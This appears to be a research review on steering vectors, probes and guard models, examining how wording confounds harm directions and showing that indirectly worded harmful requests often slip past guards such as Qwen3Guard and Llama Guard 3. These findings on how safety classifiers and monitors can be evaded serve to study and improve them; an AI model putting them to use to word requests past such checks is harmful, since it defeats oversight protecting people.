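The lowest value must come from a comparison between a prompt type with the answer filled in and one without. Braun and colleagues suggest that this is because the model is about to produce the answer when it is missing, and whatever follows the answer when it is filled in. This cannot explain the cosines of 0.32 to 0.44 between types that both stop before the answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a standard deviation of about 0.016 for the cosine between random directions in a space this large. A cosine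 of 0.07 is therefore higher than expected by chance, but the angle between the directions is still 86 degrees.

Sampling noise explains little of this. Braun and colleagues report that vectors of the same type have cosine similarities above 0.99 when each is built from 200 to 500 pairs, though that may be slightly too high for the hardest datasets. According to Braun's thesis, an individual pair difference is about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that steer best, and more than four times as long in those that steer worst. The square of that ratio is roughly (S + N)/S, where S is the squared length of the steering vector and N is the variance of the pair differences around it. N is therefore about 3S in the best datasets and more than 15S in the worst. With 250 pairs, vectors from two separate samples would have a similarity of about 0.99 in the best datasets and at most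 0.94 in the worst. A similarity of 0.94 is an angle of about 20 degrees, too small for noise to explain how one shared direction could produce vectors 70 degrees apart.

These changes are larger than a paraphrase. The two sides of a pair differ by one letter or word when the answer is filled in, but by a paragraph when an instruction is used. Rewriting harmful requests in a milder tone is a smaller change and may give higher cosines between the original and new directions.

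### Inputs that move the wrong way

The seven types gave different directions but steered about equally well. Averaged over the datasets, each raised the score of the intended answer relative to the other answer. When one type steered well on a dataset, the others tended to as well.

Although the averages don't show it, steering lowered the relative score of the intended answer for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 29% to 43% across prompt types and from 3% to 50% across datasets. At 50%, knowing the vector's intended effect doesn't help predict whether it will raise or lower that score on a given question. In the six datasets where steering worked worst, the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

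Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had already described such "anti-steerable" inputs in Llama-2-7B-Chat and an early Qwen model. In several of their 40 datasets, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on nearly half of the inputs. Part of the cause was the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that "A" and "B", and "Yes" and "No", stood for the intended answer equally often, the vectors worked better with one label than with the other, and the favoured label varied by dataset. Anyone who steers a yes/no safety judge should therefore repeat the test with the meanings of "Yes" and "No" swapped.

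In Tan and colleagues' study, datasets that steered one model well also tended to steer the other well, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That may not be true of other steering methods. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models and found that many models did not improve at all.

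Adding the same vector can raise a guard model's verdict score on some inputs and lower it on others, which can't happen with a linear probe. The average score or the flag rate could therefore rise even if many requests became less likely to be flagged. Reporting the share of inputs whose scores moved the wrong way would reveal this without any extra runs.

### What similar effects from dissimilar vectors imply

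Braun and colleagues' seven vectors have similar average effects, but they affect individual questions differently. In the thesis, Braun compared the prompt types question by question and found mixed correlations. The effects of the vector from worked examples alone were negatively correlated with those of many of the others. So the vectors differ in parts that affect the model's answers. If they differed only in parts that don't, all seven would help and harm the same questions.

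Braun interprets the results to mean that the model does not represent most of these behaviours as a single direction, and that each prompt type gives a different linear approximation to something more complicated. Another possible explanation is that some of the vectors mainly affect properties of the answer format, like those Tan and colleagues found. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, similar average effects are poor evidence that two vectors represent the same feature.

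The same could happen with harm directions in a guard model. Two directions from differently worded prompts might raise the flag rate by the same amount but flip the verdict on different requests. This would show up only when comparing verdicts on individual requests.

A high cosine also doesn't show that two directions affect a classifier in the same way. In the two-dimensional example, the direction is (2, 1) before rewording and (2, 0) after. Their cosine is 0.89, which most researchers would count as stable, but only the first direction changes the bluntness classifier's score. This can happen because the cosine weights all dimensions equally, while a classifier may depend on only a few.

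### Can researchers predict which directions will steer well?

Braun measures how well the pair differences line up using directional agreement, the average cosine between each difference and their mean. Separation is the distance between the two sides along the steering direction, relative to their spread. Datasets with higher values of either measure had larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

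Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations, and they separated the two sides with little or no overlap, even in datasets whose directions steered badly. This separation is weak evidence about the model, because Braun evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. A linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

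Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested four predictors of steerability on a broader set of six Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models and 38 datasets. Steerability is the rate at which the intended answer's relative score rises with steering strength. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the summed variances of the two sides. Mean alignment is Braun's directional agreement. Manifold capacity measures how easily the two sides can be told apart after random projection to fewer dimensions, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences occupy. The table gives the range of each predictor's correlation with steerability across the six models.

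| Predictor | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor of steerability, but mean alignment has a slightly stronger rank correlation in all six models. Intrinsic dimension fails as a general predictor because its Pearson correlation with steerability was negative in the persona datasets and positive in the truthfulness and safety datasets.

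The signal-to-noise ratio may predict steerability partly because its numerator is the vector's squared length, and a longer vector has a bigger effect at the same α. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the persona datasets and found that the full ratio predicted steerability better than the numerator alone in five of the six models.

The ratio is closely related to resampling. If the prompts are not matched in pairs, its denominator is N, so the ratio is S/N, and a high value means that few pairs are needed for a reproducible direction. This also explains why, in a simulation where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched it. But all the other features in the simulation had the same distribution on both sides of the contrast, so there was no confound. If one of them had been more common on the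 positive side, it would have lengthened the mean difference, and the ratio could have risen while the estimate moved away from the true direction.

These studies all tested chat models rather than guard models. Seven of Bhattarai and Alhanai's datasets come closest to safety classification, because they have chat models choose between safe and unsafe answers to questions on topics such as health and privacy. The signal-to-noise ratio predicted steerability at least as well on these datasets as elsewhere, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.90. Guard models are trained to separate safe from unsafe inputs, so their harm directions will probably have a high ratio and change little when the prompts are resampled. This would still be true if the harmful prompts were all blunt and the harmless ones all polite, so a stable direction could reflect tone as well as harm.

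## How does wording get into a direction meant to capture harm?

How much wording a direction contains depends on how strongly the model represents that wording and how unevenly it occurs on the two sides of the contrast. Suppose that harmful content moves an activation by a distance a along a unit vector u, and that blunt phrasing moves it by b along a unit vector w. The activation on a prompt is then

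h = m + aHu + bWw + noise

where m is a baseline, H is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and W is 1 for a blunt prompt and 0 for a polite one. Averaging each side removes most of the noise, and subtracting the averages removes m. This leaves

d = a·u + r·b·w

where r is the share of harmful prompts that are blunt minus the share of harmless prompts that are blunt. If 80% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones are blunt, r is 0.5.

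With a = 2, b = 3 and u and w at right angles, the cosine between d and u is 2/√(4 + 9r²):

| r | Direction d | Cosine with u | Share of squared length due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2u + 3w | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2u + 1.5w | 0.80 | 36% |
| 0 | 2u | 1 | 0% |

If the model represents a feature very strongly, even a slight imbalance matters. With b = 10, an r of 0.2 lowers the cosine to 0.71.

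When r is 0.5, a trained probe separates harm from bluntness better than the mean difference does, because it can learn from blunt harmless prompts and polite harmful ones that bluntness doesn't reliably predict harm. When r is 1, there are no such prompts, so no method can tell the two features apart.

### Crossing harm with wording

The remedy is a crossed design, in which researchers write harmful and harmless requests in both wordings. The four average activations in the example are:

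| | Polite | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | m | m + 3w |
| Harmful | m + 2u | m + 2u + 3w |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom one gives 2u in either column, and subtracting the left column from the right one gives 3w in either row. The researcher now has one direction for harm and another for wording.

In a real model, the harm difference may not be the same for blunt and polite requests. If it isn't, harm and wording interact, and the direction for harm depends on how the prompt is worded. The average of the two differences may then describe neither kind of request well.

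Harm and bluntness can also interact in a classifier's verdict score, with harm raising the score more in blunt requests than in polite ones. Flag rates are a poor way to look for this because they can show an interaction when the scores have none. Suppose harm adds 4 to the score, bluntness adds 2, a polite harmless request scores −5, and the classifier flags scores above 0. A blunt harmless request then scores −3, a polite harmful one −1, and a blunt harmful one 1. Harm adds 4 in both tones, but the classifier flags only the blunt harmful request.

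*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often a model gave misaligned answers when its prompt contained harmful or safe text about sports, with either a neutral framing or an instruction to imitate the text. The rate was 53.9% for harmful text with the instruction, 1.6% for harmful text with the neutral framing, and zero for safe text with either. The paper reports an interaction in these rates, but the underlying effects could still be additive because three of the four rates are at or near zero.

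*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much a conclusion can change when harm is separated from a feature that varies with it. In the original experiment, a model's hidden directive was either harmless and in keeping with its assigned persona, or harmful and at odds with it. In the Qwen3-14B results, a monitor's average suspicion was 50.5 for the harmless directives and 79.0 for the harmful ones, a gap that could reflect either harm or the clash with the persona. The later experiment added harmless directives that clashed with the persona (71.3) and harmful ones that fitted it (68.0). On average, harm accounts for 12.6 points of the original gap and the clash for 15.9. The separation was imperfect, because blind judges rated the harmful directives much more harmful when they clashed with the persona. A regression on the judges' ratings gave a coefficient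 of −8.66 for fit with the persona and only 1.45 for harm.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested the additive model in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They appended either a harm word or a neutral word of the same length to each of 96 prompts, using 24 pairs such as "bomb" and "garden". If the additive model were exact, switching from the neutral word to the harm word would always shift the activation by the same vector. In Qwen3.5-4B, just before the response, the part common to all prompts and words made up 30% of the squared length of the shift. The rest varied with the prompt, the word or the combination of the two. The formula for d therefore describes averages fairly well but individual prompts only roughly.

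### Where the imbalance comes from

Where researchers got their prompts usually determines r, which they seldom choose directly. The table gives an example of each common confound, with one harmless prompt that leaves it in and one that removes it.

| Confound | Harmful prompt | Harmless, confounded | Harmless, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | "Task 14: forge my boss's signature" | "Can you sign this PDF for me?" | "Task 14: add my signature to this PDF" |
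| Answer letter | Always ends in "(A)" | Always ends in "(B)" | Letters swapped in half the pairs |
| Topic vocabulary | "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" | "How do I bake sourdough bread?" | "How do I keep my neighbour's dog away from rat poison?" |
| Sentence form | "Write a text that tricks my aunt into sending money" | "What should I text my aunt?" | "Write a text that asks my aunt to lend me money" |
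| Length | "How do I pick the lock on a stranger's back door without waking anyone in the house?" | "How do I oil a lock?" | "How do I change the lock on my own back door without damaging the frame around it?" |
| Register | "gimme a way to read my ex's texts" | "Could you kindly explain how to archive text messages?" | "gimme a way to back up my texts" |
| Naming the concept | "Tell me an illegal way to cut my tax bill" | "Tell me a way to cut my tax bill" | "Tell me if it's illegal to cut my tax bill this way" |

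Using the same template on both sides of a contrast pair may not keep the template's wording from affecting the direction. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite across prompt formats. Changing the format moved the vectors in largely the same way, with ten directions containing 71% to 75% of the squared shift, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for random shifts. If the format simply added the same term to both sides, that term would cancel when one side was subtracted from the other, so the common shift suggests that the format interacts with the contrast.

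Questions and commands end with different punctuation, and researchers usually read the activation at the end of the prompt, where that punctuation is. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that changing a final question mark to a full stop rotated Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the end of the user's message by 7.9 degrees, compared with an average of 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts' activations.

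Harmful and safe texts can differ in length even when authors match their other properties. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, the hand-written safe texts matched the harmful ones in topic and register but were about half as long, at 17 to 18 words compared with 33 to 34.

Topic vocabulary is the hardest confound to remove, because the words in a request are also what make it harmful. When Zhang and colleagues appended an unrelated harm word to prompts that eight chat models had all answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. This rise may not be an effect of wording alone, because in a related test with harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request, so the model had in effect received a different request. Harmless prompts that the models refused gave a cleaner result. Replacing one carefully chosen word with a synonym lowered refusals by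 3 to 28 points, while replacing an inert word changed them by at most 2.

### Does a refusal direction track register?

A 2026 forum post argued that a refusal direction tracks register more than danger. Its experiment covered nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. The direction was the first principal component of the differences between 15 pairs of stock phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". The test prompts came in 20 sets of four that crossed register with danger. One set had commands to write a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and statements describing bombs or candles.

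The experiment used partial η² to measure how well each factor explained a prompt's position along the direction. Partial η² is the variation due to one factor as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation. Its mean was 0.64 for register (command or statement), 0.08 for harmful content and 0.002 for the interaction between them. Register had a significant effect in all nine models and content in five. Where content did have an effect, it was often the opposite of the one expected, with the neutral prompt further towards the refusal end than the harmful one in 77% of the sets.

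The matched prompts are a strength, but the conclusion is too broad. The refusal direction comes from only fifteen pairs of stock phrases, whereas researchers more often compute one from harmful and harmless requests. "I can't" and "Of course" also differ in register. Changing harmfulness altered little more than a word, while changing register rewrote the whole sentence, and the experiment averaged activations over all tokens. Changing register also removed the request that a model might refuse, because a statement about bombs doesn't ask for anything.

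A second direction, built from the differences between harmful and neutral commands, also responded to register (0.61) and hardly at all to content (0.006). But this direction was again a principal component, and calculating one usually involves subtracting the mean first. If that was done here, it removed the effect of content that the direction was meant to capture. Using the mean difference as the direction would have been a fairer test.

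The experiment is good evidence that a direction with "refusal" in its name can respond mostly to sentence form. It also didn't involve steering a model or checking a classifier's verdict, so it provides no evidence about what makes a model refuse or flag a request.

### An earlier case: probes for truth

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to recover knowledge from a model's activations. Contrast-consistent search, which predates the current work on harm directions, makes two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trains a probe without labels to give them opposite probabilities. Because the final word has r = 1 in this contrast, the method first subtracts the average activation for each ending.

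*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that probes can pick up features other than the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes' accuracy fell to 50%, and many of them sorted the prompts by the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The paper also proved that for any yes/no property of the questions, some probe that detects that property satisfies the method's criterion perfectly.

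Both versions of a question had the same added word, so in the additive model its effect would cancel out of the difference between their activations. One method used only these differences and still found "Banana" and "Shed", so the activations must have combined the added word with the answer.

Labels help with this problem. Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. Random words are uncorrelated with the labels (r = 0), so they don't affect a labelled mean difference even if the model represents them strongly. Only other features that correlate with harm in the prompts can get into a harm direction, but most safety datasets have many of these.

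### How researchers keep wording out of their pairs

The simplest approach is to change as little as possible between the two prompts in a pair, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did with "behind" and "beyond" the railing. Another is to repeat every request in several forms. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) pairs a harmful request for an unauthorised data transfer with a harmless one for a checklist against data leaks, and writes both in the same six forms. Zhang and colleagues tested their direction only on prompts and words they had left out when computing it. The harm word moved the activation the expected way in 95% of these cases, so the direction was not specific to a few words.

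*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automated the matching of prompts for vectors that steer a model from one word to another, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each prompt is a list of clues to a word, and the two lists in a pair share some clues. A filter drops pairs if a clue gives the answer away or if the lists differ in length by more than two tokens. GPT-4o then checks whether the lists are balanced and from the same domain. About 130 of every 500 pairs pass all the filters.

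One of their filters requires a probe to separate the two lists using the model's activations. This doesn't protect against confounds and may favour them, because a difference in length or format makes the lists easier to separate.

Because harm and vocabulary are hard to separate, it also helps to express the same harm in many different words. If each word appears in only a tenth of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, its r is 0.1.

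### Wording in the direction, or in the decision?

Finding wording in a direction doesn't show that the classifier uses it. With g again standing for the verdict score's sensitivities to the activation, adding αd changes the score by about

α(a g·u + r b g·w)

If the classifier ignores wording, g·w is zero and any change in the score is due to harm. Otherwise, some or all of the change comes from the second term. With a = 2, b = 3, r = 0.5 and equal sensitivity to harm and wording, wording accounts for 43% of the change.

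A crossed design separates the harm and wording parts of a direction, so a researcher can add each one and measure its effect on the score. The cosine between a harm direction and a wording direction is no substitute for this measurement. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changed others, across 67 behaviours and three chat models. The similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, and cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the effect on refusal.

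If wording affects only the direction, the researcher needs better prompts. If the classifier's decision also depends on wording, better prompts will help the researcher explain the classifier more accurately but won't remove that dependence.

### Evidence that classifiers use wording

Some probes depend on the wording of prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, with accuracies above 98%. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%, which shows that the datasets differ in vocabulary but not that the probes rely on it. To test this directly, they used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in the prompts while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious.

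GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. For Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the probe flagged nearly all the original prompts, 79% of the harmless versions and 4% of the paraphrased harmless versions. These are three of the four possible combinations of harm and wording. Removing the harm lowered the flag rate by about 20 points, and changing the wording lowered it by another 75, although the first drop may understate the effect of harm because the original rate was close to 100%.

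The missing test case is harmful requests in new wording, but the probes' results on unfamiliar datasets give some idea of how they would perform. Probes trained on either of two other harmful datasets recognised at most 43% of the AdvBench prompts as harmful, and in some models almost none.

The probes that Kwon (2026) trained on smaller models in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also depend on phrasing. The main probe's average score for harmful prompts was 0.97 on AdvBench, which supplied its training data, but only 0.49 on XSTest. Kwon nevertheless concluded that it detects harm rather than alarming words, because it flagged only 12% of XSTest's harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues found rates of 40% to 80%. Training on harmful prompts from several sources raised the score for XSTest's harmful prompts, but it also raised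 the share of harmless questions flagged from 12% to 64%.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any formatting that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. On datasets left out of training, its AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

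Fomin also identified 14 sparse-autoencoder features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. Removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Other features may contain the same information, in which case removing a few shortcuts would not stop the probe from depending on the datasets.

Guard models are sensitive to wording too. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Both are refusals, but the second contains the word "unsafe". They then tested six guard models on paraphrases of many responses. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

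| Original verdict | Responses with a changed verdict, range over six guards |
|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% |
| Ambiguous | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently safe | 0.06% to 0.8% |

These rates probably overstate the effect of wording alone. A response counts if any one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so more paraphrases per response mean a higher rate. The same small model generated the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the meaning, and on a standard benchmark only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. One of the listed paraphrases turns a sentence about people being required to return to their "national jurisdictions" into "They should go back to their own country". A different verdict on these two sentences would be reasonable. The two sets of paraphrases that people wrote and checked are better evidence, and the guards' scores varied on those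 as well.

A general model used as a judge can also be sensitive to the wording of its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that switching between equivalent instructions changed the share of responses that judges labeled harmful by 10.8 percentage points on average. A direction computed under one instruction may therefore not explain the verdicts under another.

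Typing errors have less to do with harm than any other change in this section. David and colleagues made about three small edits per message, such as a typo in the last word and a changed punctuation mark. A linear probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign messages, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. In a separate check with light and heavy typos, an AI judge found that models understood the request the same way in 94.6% of cases.

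Most of the loss came from where the probe read the activation. A typo turned the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. Probes that combined all the tokens in the message lost at most 0.5 points of recall. A single-position probe lost 0.6 points when David and colleagues retrained it to read the end of a short fixed text added after the message. A probe can therefore lose recall because it reads a position where typos disturb the activation, even if it hasn't learned a shortcut that associates typos with safe messages.

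Dependence on wording also varies between guard models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) set thresholds at a 1% false-positive rate. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests when the benign prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were XSTest's alarming but harmless questions, because so many of those questions scored as high as harmful requests. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in every comparison, yet it missed nearly half of Karne's indirectly worded harmful requests. A guard can therefore handle alarming vocabulary well and still miss harm that a request doesn't state openly, which is why Karne's steering experiment in Qwen3Guard targets explicitness.

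## Can a direction for wording alone flip a guard model's verdict?

A direction for wording alone can flip Qwen3Guard's verdict. The guard flagged 26% of a set of indirectly worded harmful requests. When Karne pushed their activations towards those of bluntly worded requests, without changing any text, the guard flagged all of them. A direction computed only from harmless requests raised the rate from 26% to 96%. How much this explains about the guard's ordinary verdicts depends on whether the two wordings differ in anything besides explicitness, and on how the same push would affect its verdicts on harmless requests.

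### One request at three levels of explicitness

Karne started with 714 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and kept 647. Each kept request has three versions: an indirect one that implies the aim, a direct one that states it plainly, and a blunt one that states it with nothing softened. One version is the benchmark's original text, usually the blunt one (335 requests) or the direct one (298), and a language model wrote the other two. Most of the 67 excluded requests were dropped because the model refused to rewrite them or because their direct and blunt versions were nearly the same.

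The comparison isolates wording only if all three versions ask for the same thing. Two language models checked this and rated each version's explicitness from 1 to 10, though one of them had written most of the versions. Karne accepted a set only if both models confirmed that the intent was the same and the average rating rose by at least two points from each level to the next. Two people then reviewed 100 sets without knowing the levels. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33% (guessing would give 17%), mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The difference between indirect and blunt wording, which the steering test uses, is therefore more reliable than the difference between direct and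 blunt.

With each threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, all four guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter:

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Karne argues that the guards can still rank indirect requests above benign prompts and only fail to flag them. That fits WildGuard, whose AUROC stays high, but not Llama Guard 3, whose AUROC falls from 0.99 on the blunt versions to 0.70 on the indirect ones.

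Karne also sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, a chat model that such a guard might protect. The chat model gave harmful help at least once for 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The steering test uses those 340 indirect requests because a guard matters most when the chat model would answer.

### Steering Qwen3Guard from indirect to blunt

Karne used half of the requests to compute a difference-in-means direction d (blunt minus indirect) separately at each of eight layers. These were layers 13 to 19 and 22, where a harm direction best separated harmful from harmless prompts. Karne then ran the guard on indirect requests from the other half, adding αd to the activation at every prompt token at all eight layers, without changing the threshold.

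Three other vectors of the same length served as comparisons. One was d without its component along the guard's harm direction, which came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Another was an explicitness direction from 450 harmless requests, each also in an indirect and a blunt version. The last was random. The table gives the share of indirect harmful requests that Qwen3Guard flagged:

| Strength α | Indirect to blunt | Harm component removed | From harmless requests | Random |
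|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

At α = 2, random vectors lowered the flag rate to 7%, which suggests that steering this strongly damages the model. Karne therefore reports results only up to α = 1.

A steering strength of α = 1 is meant to equal the average natural step from indirect to blunt wording, but it probably goes further, because a push at one layer stays in the residual stream and the pushes at later layers add to it. The guard's harm reading, an activation's position along the harm direction, gives a rough check. For requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version, the blunt version's reading was 2.1 standard deviations higher (in units of the spread among benign prompts). Steering raised the reading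 by 2.4 at α = 0.5 and by 3.3 at α = 1. The natural change corresponds to an α of a little over 0.4, where interpolating in the table gives a flag rate of about 80%, so the effect doesn't depend on an unnaturally large push.

### What the controls rule out

The random vectors show that disturbing the activations isn't enough to flip the verdict. Comparing against random vectors is a weak test in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction for some other difference in text, such as question versus command, would have been a stricter one.

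Directions from the two halves of the requests had a cosine of at least 0.998, so sampling noise is negligible. This direction was designed to represent wording and not harm, so resampling can reproduce a wording direction almost perfectly. Both halves also contain the rewriting model's habits, so the high cosine doesn't show that another writer's indirect and blunt versions would give the same direction.

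Removing the harm component tests whether the push works only by raising the harm reading. With it removed, the reading moved by at most 0.2 standard deviations, but at α = 0.5 the flag rate still rose by 31 points, compared with 65 for the full direction. Karne says in one place that about half of the effect remains and in another that most of it does. "About half" is the better description, because the larger share comes from α = 1, where the full direction had already reached the 100% maximum. Even half may be too high, because Karne rescaled the remaining vector to the original length, which enlarged its other components.

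A more serious problem is that the two sides of the original contrast differ in verdict as well as wording. Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of the indirect harmful requests and 99% of the blunt ones, so the vector d could contain the guard's emerging verdict, just as Yuan and Vlachos's vector separated the two labels they were testing. A direction computed from harmless requests should mostly avoid this, because the guard presumably labels nearly all of them safe in either wording. That direction still had about two thirds of the full effect at strengths up to 0.5, which makes it the best evidence in the paper that wording affects the verdict.

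However, this direction raised the harm reading about as much as d did, by 2.5 standard deviations at α = 0.5. The guard's harm direction and its explicitness direction evidently overlap. The harmful prompts used to compute the harm direction may have been blunter than the harmless ones, in which case the harm direction would partly capture wording. Alternatively, the guard may represent bluntness partly as harm. Karne removed the harm component only from d. Removing it from the harmless-text direction too would show whether wording can change the verdict without this overlap.

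### How much of the verdict does one harm direction explain?

Removing one harm direction doesn't remove all information about harm if the guard has several. Karne acknowledges this limitation, and comparing harm readings with verdicts suggests that it matters in Qwen3Guard. The table shows how many indirect requests exceed a 1% false-positive threshold on the harm reading alone, and how many the guard flags.

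| Guard | Gemma's response | Harm reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Answered | 3% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Refused | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard | Answered | 13% | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard | Refused | 40% | 55% |

In Llama Guard 3, the reading gives almost the same rates as the verdict, but the two may not pick out the same requests. In Qwen3Guard, the reading's rates are about 14 points lower than the verdict's in both groups, so the verdict must also depend on something else. That could be wording or harm information in other directions, and d may contain some of that information. Llama Guard 3 would have been the better guard for the removal test because a single direction seems to account for most of its verdict.

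Karne steered only Qwen3Guard, so the causal evidence comes from one model. Other work supports the broader idea that wording can change verdicts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that stock refusal phrases can make guards, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, label harmful responses safe, and linked this to an imbalance in training labels. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) studied probes on chat models and found that explicitness plausibly explains their readings at the last token of the request. Just before the reply, the readings follow the model's decision whether to refuse.

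### Do length and framing explain the effect?

The median length is 46 tokens for the indirect versions, 20 for the direct ones and 32 for the blunt ones. Length can't explain the whole pattern, since the flag rates rise from indirect to direct, where the text gets shorter, and again from direct to blunt, where it gets longer. But d compares indirect with blunt requests, so it may include some effect of length. Some indirect versions also put the request in a framing that the blunt versions lack, so d represents the difference in framing as well as in how explicit the wording is.

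A follow-up study, *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026), matched the lengths of its instructions at 37 to 41 tokens. Each instruction gave a robot one of five ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and a reason for doing it. The reason implied harm, stated it as a fact, or announced it as the goal, while control instructions gave a harmless reason. The table gives the share of 51 instructions per level that each guard flagged, and the share of a sample in which human annotators saw harmful intent.

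| Reason given | Human annotators | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indirect | 82% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Direct | 96% | 2% | 0% | 33% |
| Blunt | 100% | 94% | 98% | 92% |

The difference between indirect and blunt wording is larger here than in the original study, so it doesn't depend on length. But Karne and Balaji did not steer any guard, and their result concerns text rather than the direction d.

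### Is blunt wording fair evidence of harm?

A person who announces a harmful aim gives stronger evidence of it than one whose request could be read innocently. The annotators' judgements reflect this, rising from 82% to 100%. A guard that scores blunt requests higher may therefore be responding correctly to the evidence, even if the person's intent is the same.

Karne and Balaji reply that human annotators recognised most of the indirect harm, while the guards recognised almost none. But the annotators also saw harmful intent in 10% of the harmless instructions, far more often than the guards did. When Karne and Balaji lowered WildGuard's threshold until it also flagged about 10% of the harmless instructions (5 of 51), the robot completed an indirectly harmful task without a flag in only 13% of runs, and WildGuard did about as well as the annotators. Qwen3Guard did worse. At its loosest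 setting, it flagged 13 harmless instructions and still let through 33% of the runs. These figures come from only 35 harmful reasons, but they suggest that much of WildGuard's apparent failure came from a strict threshold, while Qwen3Guard also had trouble telling harmful instructions from harmless ones.

Qwen3Guard's policy is to identify requests that raise potentially harmful topics or try to obtain unsafe responses, with no exception for indirect wording. Counting its "controversial" label as unsafe didn't help it catch indirect requests. With the threshold reset to a 1% false-positive rate, the guard missed 290 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered when softer, up from 245 when that label wasn't counted as unsafe. For 86% of these requests, two automated graders both found at least one of Gemma's answers harmful, judged against the original request.

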